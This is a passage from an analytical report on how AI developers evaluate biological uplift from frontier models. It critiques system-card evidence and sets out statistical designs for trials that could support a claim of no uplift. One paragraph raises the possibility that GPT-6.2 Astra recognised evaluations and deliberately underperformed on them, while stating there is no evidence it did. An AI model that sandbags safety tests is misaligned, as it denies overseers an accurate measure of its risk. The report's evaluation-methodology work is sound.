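Anthropic does not say what feasibility score would have changed that judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. A top score of 3 is far from a cut-off of 8 but very close to a cut-off of 4, so without the cut-off, readers cannot tell how much the next model would have to improve before Anthropic changed its answer.

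The number of reports also matters. Even if each participant in both scenarios had submitted a separate report, there would have been only 32. If none scored above 3, the true rate of such scores could still be as high as 9%, by the exact bound for zero successes. The participants worked in teams, so there were fewer reports. Teams of four would have produced eight, and the bound would be 31%. This upper bound matters if an attacker could produce many plans and recognise the best one.

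Teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities. A well-resourced group might fix such problems by building its own tools. The problems therefore make a "not crossed" result more likely but are weak evidence about what the model can do.

The exercise gives good evidence that the specialists did not produce a feasible plan with this model, these tools and this much time, but weaker evidence that a better-equipped team could not, which is the kind of team Anthropic's threshold concerns. Mowshowitz thinks this improvement is unlikely to have pushed the model past the threshold, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

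### The two-expert test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published even less evidence for its claim about GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to think of new biological threats. Turner, citing the card, reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness" and struggles to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

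Removing the safeguards was a good choice, because otherwise a refusal could have been mistaken for inability. But the prompts were minimal, so the verdict applies best to an attacker who asks vague questions and gives up early, and much less to one who spends weeks refining them. "Shows weakness" also describes quality without stating a null hypothesis, so readers cannot tell whether the experts presumed the capability absent or present.

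A stronger version could have mixed the model's ideas with ideas from people of known ability and asked the experts to rate them all without knowing the source. The human ideas would provide a baseline and also a positive control, by showing whether the experts could recognise good ideas. Two raters would still be few, but OpenAI could report how often they agreed.

OpenAI was more cautious about its other new tests. One used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, and OpenAI described it as exploratory. If each result counted once as right or wrong, a score of 50% would have a 95% interval of about 29% to 71%, which is too wide to support most claims that a capability is absent. For the simulated laboratory workflow, OpenAI said it did not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift, so a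 low score cannot be read as a pass.

The model may behave differently when it is being tested, which complicates all of these results. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising evaluations, and its scores on the tests for High biological capability fell slightly. The fall could reflect chance, a real loss of ability or deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz raises deliberate underperformance as a general worry, without evidence that it happened here. It would matter less for the High rating, which OpenAI applied anyway, than for the implied claim that the model is below Critical.

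### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, aims to let outsiders follow the steps from test to conclusion. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its requests fall into six groups:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would rule a capability in or out
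- how the evaluators built and scored the test
- which version of the model they used and how they drew out its abilities
- how the model performed, with the uncertainty
- how humans performed on the same test
- how the developer interpreted the results

The examples above suggest which of these items matter most for a negative claim. With a clear statement of uncertainty, readers could tell whether the Claude Sonnet 4 trial excluded the threshold. For Mythos 5.2, they lack the score that would have ruled CB-2 in. For the two-expert test of GPT-6.2 Astra, they lack the human comparison and almost all details of the scoring.

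STREAM covers what a report discloses and sets no minimum sample size, so a developer could meet every request and still have weak evidence. Disclosure does make weak evidence easier to recognise. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used published counts to show that several negative evaluations were underpowered, which they could not have done for a verdict such as "shows weakness" reported without counts.

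AEF-1 is a standard for transparent independent assessments by outside testers. In its full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reviews its own assessment against AEF-1. SecureBio also states that OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities but did not control the methods. A self-review is weaker than an outside audit, but it gives an auditor a list of claims to check.

### Why developers report so little

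In its account of the two-expert test, OpenAI gives the most serious reason for withholding details, that publishing specific findings could be dangerous because it would draw attention to harmful biological insights. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts and answers, but a much weaker one for withholding how many ideas the experts rated, what scale they used, how often they agreed, and what result would have changed the conclusion. SecureBio publishes scores from tests about dangerous biology without publishing the answers. If even the counts are sensitive, a developer can show them in confidence to an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's opinion of whether they support the claim.

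Release schedules are another constraint. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and finished its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The 22 days between access and release were too short for any developer to run a trial like the 2025 wet-lab trial, whose participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory.

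The schedule does not explain missing thresholds, though, because a developer can set and publish them before the model exists. A developer can also add results after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a web document with a change log, so OpenAI could add later findings to the same document as the original claim. Short testing periods can still be useful for problems that are quick to find and fix. SecureBio reported a weakness in an early version's refusals, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before launch.

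Developers also argue that no single number can measure a complex capability, so experts have to weigh many tests together. Anthropic has taken this view in its policy since February 2026. Mowshowitz describes the resulting decisions as ultimately a matter of "vibes", but thinks most of them are good. Experts can use evidence that a fixed threshold would miss, such as the pattern of mistakes in the Mythos 5.2 reports.

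People can maintain a judgement despite almost any test result if they have not stated what would change it. In 2024, Planned Obsolescence described how people conclude that a model is probably safe when it fails a test, but object that the test was too easy and build a harder one when it passes. The article proposes agreeing in advance on tests realistic enough to justify burdensome action. Its example is a large trial in which non-experts get $50,000, a simple laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with AI help. The article acknowledges that people would still have to decide whether a success rate of 5% or 50% should trigger a response.

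Before testing, experts could write down which results would change their minds and which tests will count most, while still keeping their discretion. OpenAI already does part of this in its GPT-6.2 card, which lists the evaluations used to assess High and Critical biological capabilities under a separate heading from "additional informational assessments". This division prevents a developer from demoting an alarming result to background information only if the developer assigns tests to the headings before it sees the scores.

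## Planning a study that could support a claim of absence

An evaluator who hopes to write "we ruled out meaningful uplift" has to design the study to support that claim. In the invented example below, novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with an AI model. The sample sizes are based on the normal approximation for the logarithm of a ratio, which is rough when few novices succeed.

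### Claim, population and baseline

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating a result. The template covers the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison and the period, and includes a statement that any wider claim needs more evidence. Evaluators can fill in most of this before the trial. In the example, the claim is that eight weeks' access to one model does not double the share of novices who complete the procedure, compared with internet access without AI.

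A study of novices needs to define "novice". In their study of biological plans, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant subject but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. Strict criteria slow recruitment. They invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants.

The model also has to stay the same. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, the model group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the result describes a changing set of models. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the revised version of the interview study by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, one researcher reported that a model refused more requests after an update that did not change its name. Evaluators can ask the developer to keep one version available throughout. They can also check whether the internet group avoided AI by offering an "amnesty" at the end,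 when participants can admit to using it without penalty.

### Why the outcome matters so much

For a margin expressed as a ratio, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ + (1 − p₁)/p₁] / [ln(R/r)]²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the model, p₁ is the success rate with it, R is the margin and r is the true ratio. The table uses a margin of 2, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

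| Base rate | People per group, no true effect | Expected successes per group | People per group, true increase of 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,548 | 25 | 4,297 |
| 5% | 489 | 24 | 822 |
| 10% | 232 | 23 | 387 |
| 30% | 61 | 18 | 98 |

Ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes about 490 people per group when the base rate is 5%, but only 61 when it is 30%. Each group needs around 20 successes, so a harder task requires many more people. Moving from a 30% task to a 5% task multiplies the sample by eight, while raising the power from 80% to 95%, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, multiplies it by 1.75. The margin can affect sample size as much as the base rate does, but evaluators should set it according to the risk they can tolerate, not the number of people they can recruit.

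However, an easier task is usually further from the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' average score on a virology test from 0.051 to 0.277, but models of the same generation made no clear difference to whether people completed the wet-lab sequence. Written plans have a similar weakness. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out their participants' plans, so the experts' ratings are projections.

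Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on the dangerous task it stands in for. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, but a correlation that low accounts for only about 6% of the variation. No one can ethically measure uplift on the most dangerous tasks, so inferring it from results on safe tasks remains a judgement.

Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, although these sample sizes support the opposite choice. They reason that if most people succeed without AI, there is little room to detect uplift. That is a good argument against a base rate of 80%, but at 30% the success rate could still triple. A nearly impossible task is useful for showing that a model creates a new ability, but it is a poor choice for ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

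One proposed compromise is to divide the procedure into independent segments and have every participant attempt each one, even after failing the previous one. Suppose the full procedure has a 5% success rate and consists of three equally hard segments, each with a 37% success rate. If a model doubles success on the whole procedure by helping equally with each segment, it raises each segment's rate by a factor of only 1.26, and ruling out an increase that small takes about 400 people per group.

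Evaluators can do better by adding the logarithms of the three ratios and testing the total against a doubling. This test needs about 130 people per group if the segments are independent, or 210 if results on any two segments have a correlation of 0.3. But it assumes that the gains on the segments multiply in the full procedure, which may be wrong if the same people tend to succeed at all of them.

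### Margin, sample size and stopping rule

The evaluators in the example choose a task with an expected base rate of 30% and set the margin at a doubling of the success rate. Sixty-one people per group would be enough only if the model gave no help, so they recruit 100 per group. The trial then has a 94% chance of excluding a doubling if the model has no effect, 81% if it multiplies the success rate by 1.2, and 58% if it multiplies it by 1.4, which is close to the pooled estimate from the wet-lab trial.

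If the true base rate is 10%, power falls from 94% to about 50%. Hong and colleagues, whose own trial had this problem, suggest larger pilot studies. A small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of the base rate. Six successes among 20 people are compatible with a base rate as low as 12%, which would require about 190 people per group.

A safer plan is to recruit in two waves. After the first, someone counts the successes in both groups combined, without learning which group each came from. If the total is on course to fall short of the expected 60, the evaluators enlarge the second wave. They should not also test at the halfway point whether they can exclude a doubling, and stop if they can, because testing at the 5% level both then and at the end would raise the chance of wrongly clearing a model to about 8%.

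### What each result would let the evaluators write

The main analysis compares all participants by assigned group and rules out a doubling if the upper end of the 90% interval is below 2. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats the estimate for people who used the model as a secondary check. A claim of absence should hold in both analyses, because participants who ignore the model make it look harmless. The study also needs a positive control to show that the task can detect useful help.

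| Successes with internet only | Successes with the model | Ratio (90% interval) | What the evaluators could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.0 (0.70 to 1.43) | "We ruled out a doubling and did not detect uplift." |
| 30 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 1.4 (1.02 to 1.92) | "The model helped, but we ruled out a doubling." |
| 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.7 (1.23 to 2.25) | "The model helped, and we could not rule out a doubling." |
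| 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 2.7 (2.05 to 3.47) | "The model more than doubled the success rate." |
| 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.0 (0.36 to 2.76) | "We could rule out neither a doubling nor the absence of any effect." |

The first and last rows have the same estimate, but only the first supports a claim of absence. Each sentence applies to these novices, this procedure and this version of the model.

### A Bayesian decision rule

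The evaluators could instead calculate the probability, P, that uplift exceeds the margin, and decide how low it must be by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of missed uplift. Declaring absence has an expected cost of P × L, and declining to declare it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × c. Declaring absence is therefore the cheaper choice only if:

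P < c/(c + L)

The limit is 5% if missed uplift is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. With a flat prior on the log ratio, the 5% limit gives the same result as the non-inferiority test above, so using that test amounts to treating missed uplift as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

With 42 successes against 30, P is about 3%, so the evaluators would declare absence under the 5% limit but not under the 1% limit. The rule also applies to published results. If the estimates by Hong and colleagues are roughly log-normal, there is about a 7% chance that models doubled completion of the core wet-lab sequence, and a 13% chance that they would double success on a new task of the same kind. Someone who considers missed uplift ten times as bad as a false alarm would set a limit of 9% and declare absence for the core sequence but not for a new task.

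The answer also depends on the prior, which is what the evaluators believed before the trial. Suppose an optimist's best guess is that the model has no effect, but the optimist allows an 8% chance that it at least doubles success. A pessimist's best guess is that it doubles success. After the result of 42 against 30, P is about 1% for the optimist and 4% for the pessimist, so both accept the claim under the 5% limit. After 5 successes against 5, P is about 4% for the optimist and 24% for the pessimist. The optimist would then declare absence mostly because of the prior, since the trial itself could not exclude a 2.7-fold increase.

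A developer should therefore not set these numbers alone. A false alarm burdens the developer with delays and extra safeguards, but missed uplift mostly harms other people. Before the trial, a government body or independent panel could publish the weight it gives to each error and two or more priors, then accept a claim of absence only if it holds under every prior. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to run secure registers where independent reviewers check a study's methods before it starts. These registers could also record the priors and error weights.

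Independence takes some care to arrange. Two of the wet-lab trial's funders, including the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Forecasts collected in advance can inform a prior, but the forecasts for that trial were too high for both groups.

### Where the practitioners disagree

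The main disagreement is over which error to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, recommends p-values below 0.005 for novel claims because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Without a better estimate, it suggests planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which takes about 146 to 260 people per group for 80% power in a one-sided test. Vaccaro and colleagues, who worry more about missed uplift, keep the 5% level and want researchers to report both uncorrected and corrected p-values.

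The two sets of advice conflict in a superiority test, because a stricter significance level makes the test more likely to miss real uplift. The conflict largely disappears in a non-inferiority test, where the 0.005 level limits how often a dangerous model passes. At that level, the example study would need about 114 people per group for an 80% chance of clearing a model that gives no help. Both sources suggest equivalence testing when researchers expect or find no effect.

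Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal tests do "not make sense for uplift studies", but a claim of absence needs some way to show that uplift is below a margin.

Practitioners also differ on how often to run large trials. METR wants about two a year. In its February 2026 lessons from the wet-lab trial, it argues that the trial's $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, one of which cost an estimated $0.4 million and another an estimated $2.9 million. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the example's 200 participants would cost about $2.5 million, and the 978 needed at a 5% base rate would cost about $12 million. The second figure is probably too high, because most of the trial's costs were fixed.

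Vaccaro and colleagues propose running fewer trials by using benchmark scores to predict uplift from new models. Human studies would be kept for spot checks and for when a prediction is worrying. This would be much faster, but fitting a formula to make those predictions takes many completed trials. Their review lists nine published evaluations, four of which gave no effect size.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, since no single study can settle whether a system is safe. METR agrees that trials should not replace other evidence. It also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop. A developer that has them ready can act on a result like "we could not rule out a doubling" without waiting for a larger study.

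### Remedies for small samples

Studies that are each too small can be combined. The standard method weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise studies count for more. With the final success counts from the wet-lab trial (4 of 77 against 5 of 76) and the Los Alamos pilot (4 of 5 against 3 of 5), this method gives the ten-person pilot about 70% of the weight, because its much higher success rates make its ratio of success rates look more precise. The pooled ratio is 1.14, with a 90% upper bound of about 2.05.

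That figure is unreliable because the approximation breaks down with five people per group, the tasks differed, and at Los Alamos staff helped people who got stuck. Pooling works best when studies share tasks and baselines, which is one reason the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want common task libraries. Pooling also requires published data, but only one of the nine evaluations reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues had public data.

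Repeated small trials can be as informative as one large trial. At a 30% base rate, ten trials with 20 people per group are together as precise as one with 200 per group if the model's effect is the same in all of them. If the effect varies between tasks, ten trials on different tasks are better evidence about the average. With a standard deviation between tasks of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale and a pooled ratio of 1, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average effect is a ratio of about 1.3 for the ten trials, compared with about 1.7 for one large trial on a single task. But an attacker may face a task where the model helps more than average, and the corresponding bound for the next task is about 1.8 even after all ten trials.

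The developer has to commit to pooling every trial. Otherwise it could keep running small trials until one cleared the model. If the true effect were exactly a doubling, at least one of ten trials would wrongly rule out a doubling about 40% of the time.

Sharing a comparison group further reduces the number of participants needed. Four separate trials of four models, each with 100 people per group, need 800 participants. One trial with 75 people on each model and 150 in a shared internet-only group gives the same precision with 450. But if the internet-only group happens to do unusually well, all four models will look safer than they are.

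METR suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models come out. Reusing an old comparison group in such a trial would be risky because later recruits might be less able. If their success rate without AI were 24%, compared with 30% in the old group, a model that raised it by half, to 36%, would appear to give only a 1.2-fold increase. The evaluators would have to keep assigning some new participants to the internet group and compare each model's users with members of that group recruited at the same time.
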